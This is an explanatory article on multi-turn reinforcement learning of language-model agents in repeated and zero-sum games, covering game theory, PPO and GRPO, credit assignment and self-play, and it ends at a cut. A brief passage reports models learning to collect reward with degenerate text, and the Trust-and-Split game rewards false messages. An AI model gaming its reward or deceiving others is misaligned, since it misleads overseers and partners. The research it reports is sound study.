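# Multi-turn reinforcement learning of language-model agents in games, and the strategic behaviour it produces

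## Repeated games and how language models are trained by reward

Multi-turn reinforcement learning trains a language model on a whole sequence of its responses. The model replies, the situation changes, and the model replies again. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters according to the reward the sequence earned. In a game, another agent with its own payoffs also changes the situation. That agent may be a scripted program, a second language model or a copy of the model in training. Researchers use games such as price bargaining, the iterated prisoner's dilemma and hidden-role games (in which some players conceal which side they are on) because a program can compute the score exactly, and because game theory often predicts how a player who wants only points would behave.

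The subject draws on two older fields, game theory and reinforcement learning. Game theory is used to analyse how well strategies do against each other, and reinforcement learning is used to adjust a model towards behaviour that has earned more reward so far.

### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

A game consists of players, the moves available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below are the usual ones. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used the same payoffs to train language models in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*.

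| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell goes to the player who chooses the row.

A strategy is a player's complete plan of action. A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against a given strategy of the other player. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best response to either move, since it earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by switching alone. The game's only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player 1 when both could have had 3. Games with this conflict between individual gain and joint outcome are called social dilemmas. Two-player zero-sum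 games have no such conflict, because one player's gain is always the other's loss, so there is no joint outcome to improve.

### Playing the game again

When the same two players meet repeatedly and remember what happened, each can make the next move depend on earlier ones. A strategy is now a rule that picks a move after every possible history. Three such rules recur throughout the research:

- Always-defect ignores the history and defects in every round.
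- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the other player's previous move.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, and from then on defects in every round.

Whether a player does better by cooperating with a tit-for-tat or grim-trigger opponent depends on how much future rounds count. Game theorists express this with a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, where a point in the next round is worth δ points now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry notes that treating δ as the probability that the game continues for another round, instead of as a discount, makes little mathematical difference. If δ is that probability, the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average.

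Take a grim-trigger opponent. A player who always cooperates earns 3 in every round, which is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects at once earns 5, then faces defection for ever and can do no better than defect as well, for 1 a round. That stream is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is therefore a best response when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), that is, 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, that is, δ ≥ 1/2.

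Waiting a few rounds before defecting does not help, since the player faces the same comparison in every later round. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) states the condition in general form. With payoffs rescaled so that mutual defection gives 0 and a lone defector gets 1, two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium when r + δ ≥ 1, where r is the payoff for mutual cooperation. In the table above r is 1/2, which gives the same threshold, δ ≥ 1/2.

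Tit-for-tat is more lenient, so a player can also exploit it by defecting, cooperating while the tit-for-tat player retaliates, and then defecting again. The payoffs are 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, with a discounted value of 5/(1 − δ²). Constant cooperation does at least as well as this pattern only when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5/(1 − δ²), which simplifies to 3(1 + δ) ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3. No other pattern needs checking, because a tit-for-tat player's next move depends only on the opponent's last one. A best response therefore needs only one fixed choice for rounds in which the tit-for-tat player is about to cooperate and one for rounds in which that player is about to defect.

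| Discount factor | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, defecting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 2/3 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 26.3 |

The table gives total discounted payoffs against a tit-for-tat player. At δ = 0.6, steady defection yields a lower payoff than cooperation, but alternating between defection and cooperation yields a higher one. An evaluation that tested a reciprocating agent only against a constant defector would miss the advantage of alternating.

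Leniency helps when players make mistakes. A grim-trigger player never cooperates again after its partner slips once, whereas a tit-for-tat player resumes as soon as the partner does. But when two tit-for-tat players meet, a single accidental defection sets off a long chain in which they take turns punishing each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any error rate between zero and one half lowers their long-run average payoff to that of two players who choose at random, which is 2.25 a round when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. A variant called generous tit-for-tat, which forgives a third of defections at these payoffs, largely avoids the problem. Errors matter for language models because they usually pick their words by random sampling, so even a model with a strong habit of reciprocity will sometimes defect by accident.

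The political scientist Robert Axelrod made tit-for-tat famous in the early 1980s, when he invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament. Tit-for-tat won that tournament and a second one with 63 entries, but it came fourteenth out of fifty in a close replication about twenty years later. No strategy is best against every field of opponents, so a score in a repeated game means little unless we know who the opponents were.

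### Many equilibria, and the problem of the last round

Two always-defect players are in equilibrium at any discount factor, and two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium when δ is at least 1/2. By the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, almost any average payoffs the game can produce arise in some equilibrium, provided each player gets more than they could guarantee themselves against the most hostile opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, that guaranteed payoff is 1 per round. There are equilibria with cooperation in every round, in no rounds, and in any fraction of rounds in between. Assuming that players are in equilibrium therefore reveals little about how much they cooperate, and the outcome of a learning process depends on where the players start and how they learn.

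If the players know which round is last, the theoretical prediction changes to mutual defection in every round. In the last round, the players have no later rounds to influence, so they face the one-shot game and both defect. Their moves in the round before therefore can't affect what happens in the last round, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. It implies that mutual defection throughout is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only one in which both players' strategies are best responses after every possible history, including histories that never occur.

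The argument rests on assumptions that philosophers and economists dispute. Each player must be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. They must remain certain even after a long run of mutual cooperation, which the theory rules out. If a player sees even a slight chance that the other reciprocates, cooperating for much of the game can be rational. People play long games of known length much as they play open-ended ones until the last few rounds. In many experiments, language models are told the number of rounds, so a model's final move roughly indicates whether its earlier cooperation depended on having more rounds to play.

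### Markov games and private information

A Markov game can describe both the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where every round has the same payoffs, and bargaining, where each offer changes which offers make sense next. It consists of a set of possible states, the moves open to each player in each state, a reward for each player that depends on the state and everyone's moves, the probability of each next state, and the probability of each starting state. The next state may depend only on the current state and moves, so the state has to include whatever part of the history still matters.

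Players often see different parts of the state. In Trust-and-Split, a game that Piche and colleagues designed for language models, each player receives a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, then both simultaneously propose how many coins to keep. Total payoffs are highest if the coins go to whoever values them more, but players can learn who that is before proposing only from the messages, so both honest and false messages can be useful.

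### A language model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is already a policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. To have the model play a game, an experimenter puts the rules and the history so far into the prompt. The model writes a reply, which may include reasoning or a message to the other player, and a program reads the move from it.

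Training then repeats a short cycle:

1. The current model plays a batch of games.
2. A program computes, for each turn, the return, which is the sum of the rewards from that turn onward.
3. It subtracts an estimate of the return that was to be expected in that situation. The difference is the advantage.
4. It changes the model's parameters a little, so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so.
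5. The updated model plays new games.

The return usually discounts later rewards by a factor γ, so the return from turn t is r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} and so on. This is the same arithmetic as for δ in the worked example, but γ is a setting of the training program, and the rules the model reads need not mention it. Piche and colleagues trained on ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with γ at 0.9, far above both thresholds for an open-ended game. They also tried games of random length and found no difference in the results.

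The advantage is simple to define and harder to estimate, especially over many turns in which another agent's moves also affect the return.

### The policy-gradient update

The fourth step needs a rule for turning advantages into parameter changes. The oldest such rule still in wide use is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. For each action in the batch it takes the gradient of the logarithm of that action's probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely, and multiplies it by the advantage:

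change in parameters ∝ average of (advantage × gradient of log π(action | situation)),

where π is the policy. On average this moves the parameters in the direction that raises the expected return fastest.

Suppose a policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of defecting, and currently defects half the time against an opponent who always cooperates. Defecting pays 5 and cooperating pays 3, so the expected payoff is 4 and the advantages (payoff minus expected payoff) are +1 and −1. The gradient of the log-probability is +1/2 for defection and −1/2 for cooperation. Multiplying each advantage by its gradient gives +1/2 in both cases, so the update makes defection more likely whichever move the policy samples. Using the raw payoffs instead would give 5 × 1/2 = 2.5 after a defection and 3 × (−1/2) = −1.5 after a cooperation. The average is still 1/2, but individual updates would go in opposite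 directions. Subtracting the expected return leaves the average direction unchanged and removes much of the noise, which matters a great deal when every sample is an entire game.

The reinforcement learning update treats the opponent as a fixed part of the environment. When two learners in a social dilemma each use it to maximise their own reward, they tend to end up in mutual defection.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2017, reduces the risk of taking several update steps from one batch of games. Practitioners like to reuse batches because playing games is slow, but after the first step the batch comes from an out-of-date policy, and large steps on old data can make the model much worse. PPO compares each action's probability under the new policy with its probability when sampled. If the ratio of new to old is ρ and the advantage is A, PPO maximises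 the smaller of ρA and the same product with ρ held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a common choice, an action with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once it has become 20 per cent more probable than when sampled.

PPO normally trains a second network, called the value network or critic, alongside the policy to estimate the expected return. This adds a large model to train, and Piche and colleagues note that value networks have often been unstable or ineffective with language models.

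Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek developed in 2024 while working on mathematical problems, does not use a critic. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores them, and the group's mean score serves as the expected return. If four answers to a mathematics problem score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5, and the advantages are +0.5 for the correct answers and −0.5 for the wrong ones. The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores and keeps PPO's limit on the ratio. If all the answers in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the group gives no training signal. The comparison is fair because every answer starts from the same prompt. In a game, this is true only in the first round, because after that each copy of the game has its own history.

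### Keeping the model close to where it started

A game's score doesn't measure whether the model still writes sensible language, so training objectives often include a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Drift is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between a text's probability under the current model and its probability under a frozen copy of the original, averaged over text that the current model writes. It is zero when the two models agree, and a coefficient sets how much reward is subtracted for a given amount of drift. Piche and colleagues set the coefficient to 0.001 in their two games of dividing items and to zero in the prisoner's dilemma, where the move is one of two labels. A strong penalty would also keep a model close to its initial habits of play, so the coefficient matters when studying how far reward alone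 can change behaviour.

Most of the experiments on small open models also save memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weights and adds two thin matrices, B and A, beside a large weight matrix W. The model computes with W plus a scaled copy of the product BA, and training changes only B and A, which together are called an adapter. Piche and colleagues used adapters of rank 32, which for a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix means training 256,000 numbers instead of 16 million. One of their training runs on the prisoner's dilemma took about six hours on a single H100 processor. Because an adapter is small, an experimenter can store many past versions of a player and reuse them as opponents. Switching the adapter off recovers the starting model.

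### How models play without this training

To judge how training on game rewards changes a model, we need to know how models play as released. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) tested three older models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in ten-round games with neutrally named options. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 played much like a grim-trigger player: after its partner defected once, it never cooperated again, even though the partner cooperated from then on. When told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating in the third round. In the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones, GPT-4 failed to match a partner who alternated between the options. It coordinated better when first prompted to predict the partner's move.

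Newer models do not share a single style. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and ten announced rounds in the standard prisoner's dilemma. Overall cooperation ran from 1.5 per cent to 71.5 per cent. Three models show how differently similar prompts can turn out (all figures in per cent):

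| Model | Cooperation in the last round | Cooperation after the other cooperated | Cooperation after the other defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.0 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | below 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 played close to tit-for-tat and often kept cooperating when defection could not be punished. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most games through round nine and then always defected, as a player who looks ahead to the end would. Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation in itself, but concedes that they may fail to apply backward induction, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The precise figures warrant some caution because the strongest models met only scripted opponents, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent, and the paper gives the same overall rates for the prisoner's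 dilemma in one place and for a wider set of cooperation games in another.

People cooperate more when they will play the same partner again. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), they cooperated in 56.1 per cent of decisions with a fixed partner and in 28.5 per cent when partners changed. Most of the open models in the comparison cooperated about as much in both conditions, or more when partners changed. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Phi rose from 28 to 50 per cent when partners changed. High cooperation in such models is poor evidence of reciprocity, because repetition, which makes cooperation rational, seems to make little difference to them.

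Cooperation rates also change with details that theory treats as irrelevant. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number does not change any best response or equilibrium. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, scaled payoffs this way for five commercial models, each playing against itself for ten rounds. Cooperation by Grok 4.20 ranged from 27 to 91 per cent depending on the multiplier, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed between 37 and 45 per cent. With payoffs so small that no number in the prompt exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative.

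The results differ again when models write a whole strategy instead of choosing single moves. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four recent models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the prisoner's dilemma, then simulated populations of twelve players in which successful types replace unsuccessful ones. When the three types started in equal numbers, cooperative players took over most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt style, and neutral players narrowly led in the other two. GPT-5.4 Mini produced the most cooperative outcomes, although small OpenAI models of the preceding generation were at the bottom of Affonso's ranking. The two results need not conflict, because the models were told which types of strategy to write and the simulation measures how well each type performs.

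Because baselines are so unstable, a cooperation rate from one study cannot serve as the baseline for training in another. The comparison has to use the same model, prompt, payoffs and opponents before and after training. Piche and colleagues report such a baseline for several small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Before training, all of them scored more per round in the iterated prisoner's dilemma than the 1 point that mutual defection gives.

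## Assigning credit across turns and players

In most reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming, an episode is a single answer scored by a program, and successive questions are unrelated. In multi-turn training, an episode is a whole game. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a game as decisions at two levels, turns and tokens. At turn k, the model faces a state s_k and takes an action a_k, which is everything it writes on that turn, including its reasoning. It chooses that text one token at a time. Training aims to raise the expected total reward over all K turns, r_1 + r_2 + … + r_K.

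Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *SPIRAL* that with only one turn, the problem reduces to a contextual bandit, in which each choice earns its reward immediately and affects nothing later. In a multi-turn game, a move also changes what the model faces next. For example, defecting against a grim-trigger player earns the most points in that round but can lower the model's total score, because the other player then defects in every later round.

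The training program has to work out which of many decisions produced a good or bad return, a problem called credit assignment. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, a 2026 paper on command-line agents, describes credit across turns as "less settled" than credit within a single response.

### Credit by game, by turn and by token

The simplest method is broadcasting. The program computes one advantage for the whole game and copies it to every turn and every token. This blames or rewards a turn for points the player had already won or lost before it. Take two three-round prisoner's dilemmas with the usual payoffs:

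| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A, payoff | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Game A, return from this round on | 6 | 1 | 0 | |
| Game B, payoff | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Game B, return from this round on | 2 | 2 | 1 | |

In the last round, the player in game A cooperated with a defector and got 0, while the player in game B defected and got 1. The games' totals, 6 and 2, average 4. Broadcasting each total minus this mean gives every move in game A an advantage of +2 and every move in game B an advantage of −2, so training makes the worse final move more likely. Comparing only the returns from round three onward, which are 0 and 1, gives advantages of −0.5 for game A and +0.5 for game B.

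Broadcasting can also distort the mean. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a common version in which the program copies each run's score to all its turns before averaging, so longer runs count for more. If a model wins a three-turn game (score 1) and loses a nine-turn game (score 0), the mean is 3/12, or 0.25, although the model won half its games.

Turn-level returns help only if the game gives rewards before it ends. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, every turn has the same return, so the turn-level method assigns the same credit as broadcasting. Discounting reduces the credit for early turns but doesn't separate good turns from bad ones. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models on group conversations and the hidden-role game Werewolf. They point out that when the reward comes only at the end, a poor turn can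 get a high advantage because the conversation happened to end well. Zero-sum games make this worse, because one side wins even if both play badly.

GRPO gives every step in a run the same advantage, including steps that make success less likely. *ProAS* (2026) measured the effect of such steps by inserting unreasonable actions into an agent's run and sampling 50 continuations from the same state with and without them. The success rate fell after the bad actions.

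PPO can assign credit more finely still, by having its critic estimate the expected return at every token. When only the final outcome is rewarded, however, PPO treats the whole conversation as one very long sequence, and Jiang and colleagues report that this makes the token-level advantages noisier as the number of turns grows. Piche and colleagues instead compute one figure per turn and copy it to every token in that turn, so sound reasoning gets the same credit as a careless move that follows it.

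### Why the usual group is missing

GRPO needs several answers to the same prompt, but in a game the prompt contains everything that has happened so far. A prisoner's dilemma without messages has four possible outcomes per round, and so 1,024 possible histories after five rounds. Once players exchange messages, two games almost never produce the same prompt.

The program could create the missing group by sampling several replies at every turn and playing each one to the end. With eight continuations from each turn, a ten-turn game would require 8 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 440 turns, compared with 80 for eight complete games. The number of turns grows with the square of the game's length, and Piche and colleagues rule out the method because it requires too much computation.

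For agents working alone, states sometimes recur. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of online shopping, where an agent reaches the same web page in several runs and the program can group those moments together. States rarely recur in free-text negotiations. For teams of cooperating models, Zhao and colleagues (2026) form groups by agent and by turn in *Stronger-MAS*. They report accuracy of 96.0 to 99.5 per cent on long planning tasks, compared with 14.0 to 47.0 per cent for single-agent training. The two setups differ in the number of agents as well as the grouping, so the comparison does not show how much the grouping contributed.

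### Games from the same seed

Piche and colleagues still use groups, but require their members to have less in common. They start N environments, each with its own random seed, and play K complete games from each seed. The seed fixes everything the game's rules leave to chance, so in Trust-and-Split, players receive the same hidden hands in the same rounds across all K games. The players' messages and proposals can still differ.

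For game k, the advantage at turn t is the return from that turn minus the mean return at the same turn in the other K − 1 games:

A_t(k) = G_t(k) − [sum of G_t(m) over all other games m] / (K − 1).

Suppose four games share a seed, and one player's returns from some turn onward are 10, 6, 4 and 8.

| Game | Return | Mean of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| 2 | 6 | 7.33 | −1.33 |
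| 3 | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| 4 | 8 | 6.67 | +1.33 |

Including each game in its own baseline would give a mean of 7 and advantages of 3, −1, −3 and 1, which are three quarters as large as when the game is left out. Leaving the game out also means the baseline cannot depend on the move it is used to judge, so subtracting the baseline does not change the average direction of the update.

The shared seed removes luck from the comparison. A player who drew the winning hand in most rounds will earn more than one who did not, whatever either proposed, so measuring against the mean of all games would make that player's moves look better than they were. Because the prisoner's dilemma has no chance in its rules, all its games count as having the same seed, and the baseline is the mean of the batch. In single-agent training, *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) similarly compares whole runs that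 start from the same instruction and initial state.

The method requires NK complete games but no critic. Its weakness is that games with the same seed still have different histories. Suppose cooperation breaks down in round three of one game but survives in the others. A player in that game may then choose the best available move every time and still get negative advantages, because the baseline comes from games in which both players were still cooperating. These errors add noise that averages out over many games. Sharing a seed helps more in some games than in others, and it makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma.

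### A separate baseline for each role

When one model plays both sides of a zero-sum game, the mean return pooled across both sides is useless as a baseline. One player's return is always minus the other's, so the mean is zero even when one seat has a large advantage. For example, if the first player wins 70 per cent of games and the second wins 30 per cent, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, their expected returns are +0.4 and −0.4.

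Liu and colleagues handle this with role-conditioned advantage estimation. The program keeps a running average b for each game G and role p. After each game it updates the average and subtracts it from the player's result R:

b_{G,p} ← αb_{G,p} + (1 − α)R_p, then A_{G,p} = R_p − b_{G,p}.

With α set to 0.95, a result from 14 games ago carries about half the weight of the latest one. In the example, once the averages have settled, a win counts as about +0.6 for the first player and +1.4 for the second, who was expected to lose. A loss counts as about −1.4 for the first player and −0.6 for the second.

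This corrects for the benefit of playing from a particular seat, but it still broadcasts a single advantage to all of a player's turns in a game, because Liu and colleagues reward only the final result and do not discount.

Liu and colleagues also trained a model with plain REINFORCE, without a baseline. Its written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, leaving little more than the move itself. Its accuracy on mathematics tests fell from 35 to 12 per cent at around step 150. With role baselines, responses stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters. Liu and colleagues call the failure "thinking collapse" and attribute it to noisy gradients. In one place they say it happens within 100 steps, and in another after 200.

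In a zero-sum game, a baseline pooled across both roles averages zero, which is equivalent to having no baseline, so the experiment does test the value of separating the roles. The size of the effect is harder to explain. Liu and colleagues report that the first player won 48.7 per cent of self-play games at step 128 of training. With so even a split, the average role baseline is close to zero, and subtracting it changes very little. The first player may have had an advantage in some of the individual games and the second player in others, but the overall figure cannot confirm this.

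Yuan and colleagues combine separate roles with turn-level returns. For each turn, they add up the rewards from that turn to the end of the game, then subtract that role's mean return across all turns. This works poorly in games with steady rewards. A player who gets a reward of 3 in each of ten rounds has returns of 30, 27, 24 and so on down to 3, with a mean of 16.5. The first move gets +13.5 and the last −13.5, although the player did equally well throughout. Comparing returns at the same turn, as Piche and colleagues do, would give zero for both.

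Yuan and colleagues tested the two parts of their method by removing them one at a time. These results are for a four-billion-parameter model trained only on tic-tac-toe, so Connect Four and Leduc Hold'em, a small poker game, were new to it. The scores are normalised returns for moving first and for moving second, and higher is better.

| | Tic-tac-toe | Connect Four | Leduc Hold'em |
|---|---|---|---|
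| Full method | 75.30 / 32.10 | 30.65 / 14.85 | 58.36 / 27.65 |
| Without turn-level returns | 74.60 / 24.15 | 26.75 / 12.30 | 48.34 / 41.34 |
| Without separate roles | 82.70 / 31.20 | 25.40 / 10.50 | 51.04 / 49.88 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that both parts are essential. The Connect Four scores support this, but when moving first in tic-tac-toe the model did better without separate roles, and when moving second in Leduc Hold'em it did better without either part. Their narrower finding that separating roles matters mainly where the roles have different returns is easier to accept. Separating them made little difference in the cooperative card game Hanabi, where both players receive the same reward.

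### Passing the final score back through a critic

Jiang and colleagues use one model to play every participant in a conversation at once, a setting that neither kind of baseline was designed for. The "group" consists of these participants, who all influence one another and the outcome, so comparing their scores would not show how well each had done from the same starting point. In Werewolf, the comparison would mostly show which team had won.

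As an example of broadcasting, Jiang and colleagues describe MemAgent, a system that reads a long document in pieces and spreads one final reward over all its earlier steps. They borrow its multi-turn structure but assign credit differently, with a learned critic in two stages:

1. The program treats each turn as one step and takes the critic's estimate at the turn's last token as the value of that turn. It assigns the final score to the last turn and passes it backwards, using the differences between successive estimates to give each turn its own advantage.
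2. It treats that advantage as a reward at the end of the turn and repeats the calculation over the turn's tokens.

Unlike broadcasting, a critic can in principle penalize a bad turn even when the player goes on to win. For example, it can do so if its estimate of the chance of winning falls from 0.5 before the turn to 0.2 after it. This depends on the critic's estimates being accurate for unfinished conversations.

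| | Credit for a turn starts from | The program compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Piche and colleagues | Return from that turn on | Other games with the same seed, at the same turn |
| Yuan and colleagues | Return from that turn on | All turns played in that role |
| Liu and colleagues | Final result | Running average for that game and role |
| Jiang and colleagues | Final score, passed back turn by turn | A critic's estimates |

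Another option is to change the score itself, as *STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) does. The paper argues that the result of a game doesn't show whether the player used reasoning that would be useful elsewhere or tricks that only work in that game. GPT-4 reads the game and gives two scores, φ for how abstract the reasoning is (from 0 to 1) and ψ for whether it develops over the turns (from −1 to 1). The new advantage is A × φ + 0.2 × ψ, where A is SPIRAL's advantage, so a won game with A = 0.6, φ = 0.5 and ψ = −1 gets 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. In a lost game A is negative, so a low φ shrinks the penalty. Oddly, this means a player who loses with narrow reasoning is penalized less than one who loses with abstract reasoning. The method also still gives only one number for the whole game.

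### Opponents that keep changing

All these estimates assume that future games will resemble past ones, so they soon go out of date when the opponent is also learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against an opponent who cooperates half the time earns an average of 3 points a round. Once the opponent has learned to defect 90% of the time, defecting earns an average of only 1.4. Reinforcement learning researchers call the learner's environment non-stationary because it changes in this way even though the rules stay the same. An experimenter can limit the problem through the choice of opponent.

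A fixed opponent removes the problem but encourages the learner to specialise. Liu and colleagues trained one model against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and the trained model's win rate rose from 0 per cent at step 16 to 62.5 per cent at step 384. They interpreted this as the model learning to exploit one opponent's habits, because it improved less on other tasks than it did with self-play. Yuan and colleagues found a similar trade-off with fixed expert opponents. Their tic-tac-toe model scored 88.00 when moving first, against 75.30 after self-play, but its Connect Four score fell from 30.65 to 20.35. A model trained against a fixed poker opponent scored zero in every game except poker. Zeros across such different games may mean that the model could no longer produce usable moves, and not just that it played badly.

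In self-play the opponent improves along with the learner, so the win rate no longer measures progress. Against its own version from 16 steps earlier, the self-play model of Liu and colleagues won 52.3 per cent of games at step 16 and 50.9 per cent at step 384. Self-play can also cycle through strategies without making the player stronger. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player could switch from always choosing rock to always choosing paper, then scissors, then rock again, beating its previous version each time.

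Piche and colleagues guard against this with a buffer of earlier versions of the model. Before each game, the program draws the opponent from the buffer with probability ρ and otherwise uses the current model. They set ρ to 0.5, so on average half the games are against an older version. Raising ρ makes the opponents more varied and slower to change, but less up to date. The buffer does not change the learner's reward, and on its own it did not prevent mutual defection in their social dilemmas.

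### Illegal and malformed moves

Language models sometimes give a move in a format the game program can't read, or choose a move the rules forbid, and the experimenter has to decide how to handle these cases.

Yuan and colleagues end the game when a player makes an invalid move and deduct 10 points, while every valid move earns 0.05. Since they scale the game rewards to a maximum of 4, they penalise an invalid move far more heavily than a loss. The penalty also brings back the credit problem, because it counts towards the return from every earlier turn. A player who makes four sound moves and then writes an unreadable fifth gets a return of about −10 for each of the five turns. Yuan and colleagues also give a reward of up to 0.5 per turn for short replies, and over a long game these rewards can add up to as much as the reward for some game results.

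Jiang and colleagues withhold reward instead. They use GPT-5 to check whether each turn sounds natural for a player in the game, contains some reasoning, follows the format and avoids faults such as repeating the instructions or mixing languages. A turn that fails gets a turn-level reward of zero, even if the player goes on to win. This judges turns one by one, which a final score cannot do, but it also makes GPT-5's judgements part of the objective. Jiang and colleagues say that training easily fails without this filter, a first round of training on good example games and a rule for stopping early, with models learning to collect the reward by producing degenerate text.

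A third option is to ask the model again until it produces a valid move, but retries can slow training when a run goes wrong. In some of Piche and colleagues' runs, the probabilities the model used when generating text diverged from those the training program computed for the same text. The updates got worse, the language drifted, and the model began to miss the required format. These failures led to more retries, which slowed the games and left fewer updates in the same training time. When they applied their settings for Qwen models to Olmo 3 7B, from another model family, all three runs ended in malformed output after roughly 400 steps. Poor play at the end of a training run can therefore have a technical or a strategic cause, and the average reward alone is not enough to determine which.

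## Self-play in zero-sum games

In self-play, one model plays both sides of a game. Liu and colleagues use the same parameters for both players, and the prompt tells the model which player it is. When the model improves in one role, it becomes a stronger opponent for the other.

Evenly matched opponents are useful because policy-gradient methods learn little from lopsided games. If a player receives +1 for a win, with probability p, and −1 for a loss, the expected reward is 2p − 1 and the variance is 4p(1 − p). The variance is 1 in an even match but only 0.19 when p is 0.95. A player who always loses gets the same reward every time, so every advantage is zero once the baseline has converged to that reward. The model that Liu and colleagues trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was close to this point at first, when it won no games.

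The two roles in a zero-sum game need separate responses. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves that GRPO gets no signal from the game if a program scores the same response once for each player within one group, because the rewards r and −r multiply the same gradient and cancel.

### Why an equilibrium strategy cannot be exploited

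In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least their equilibrium payoff, whatever the opponent does. Suppose player A gets v at equilibrium, so player B gets −v. B's strategy is a best response to A's, so B cannot get more than −v by switching to another strategy. Because the payoffs sum to zero, A still gets at least v if B switches. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) therefore treats the equilibrium as a reasonable goal for self-play.

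In rock-paper-scissors, the value v is zero, and a player who picks each move with probability 1/3 breaks even on average against anyone. That player still only breaks even against someone who always picks rock, even though playing paper would win every time. An equilibrium strategy limits losses but doesn't take full advantage of a weak opponent.

Kuhn poker, a game in most of the experiments below, shows why such a strategy may have to bluff. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card, and may then pass or bet one more chip. A player facing a bet folds or calls, and the higher card wins if nobody folds. Suppose the first player holds the jack. Passing loses one chip. If the first player bets, an opponent with the king calls, and an opponent with the queen calls with probability c, so the average result is −1 + (1 − 3c)/2. Betting is therefore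 better than passing only when c is below 1/3, and worse when c is above 1/3. At equilibrium c is 1/3, and the first player may bluff with any probability up to 1/3, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the game's equilibrium value as an average loss of 1/18 of a chip per hand for the first player.

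Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as the average amount a player could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their strategies. If both players always choose rock, each could gain 1 by switching to paper, so their exploitability is 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* adds the two gains instead of averaging them, which gives 2, so figures from different papers are not always comparable. Liu and colleagues report only win rates, although Kuhn poker is small enough for a program to compute exploitability exactly by trying all 64 pure strategies of each player.

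### Cycling in self-play

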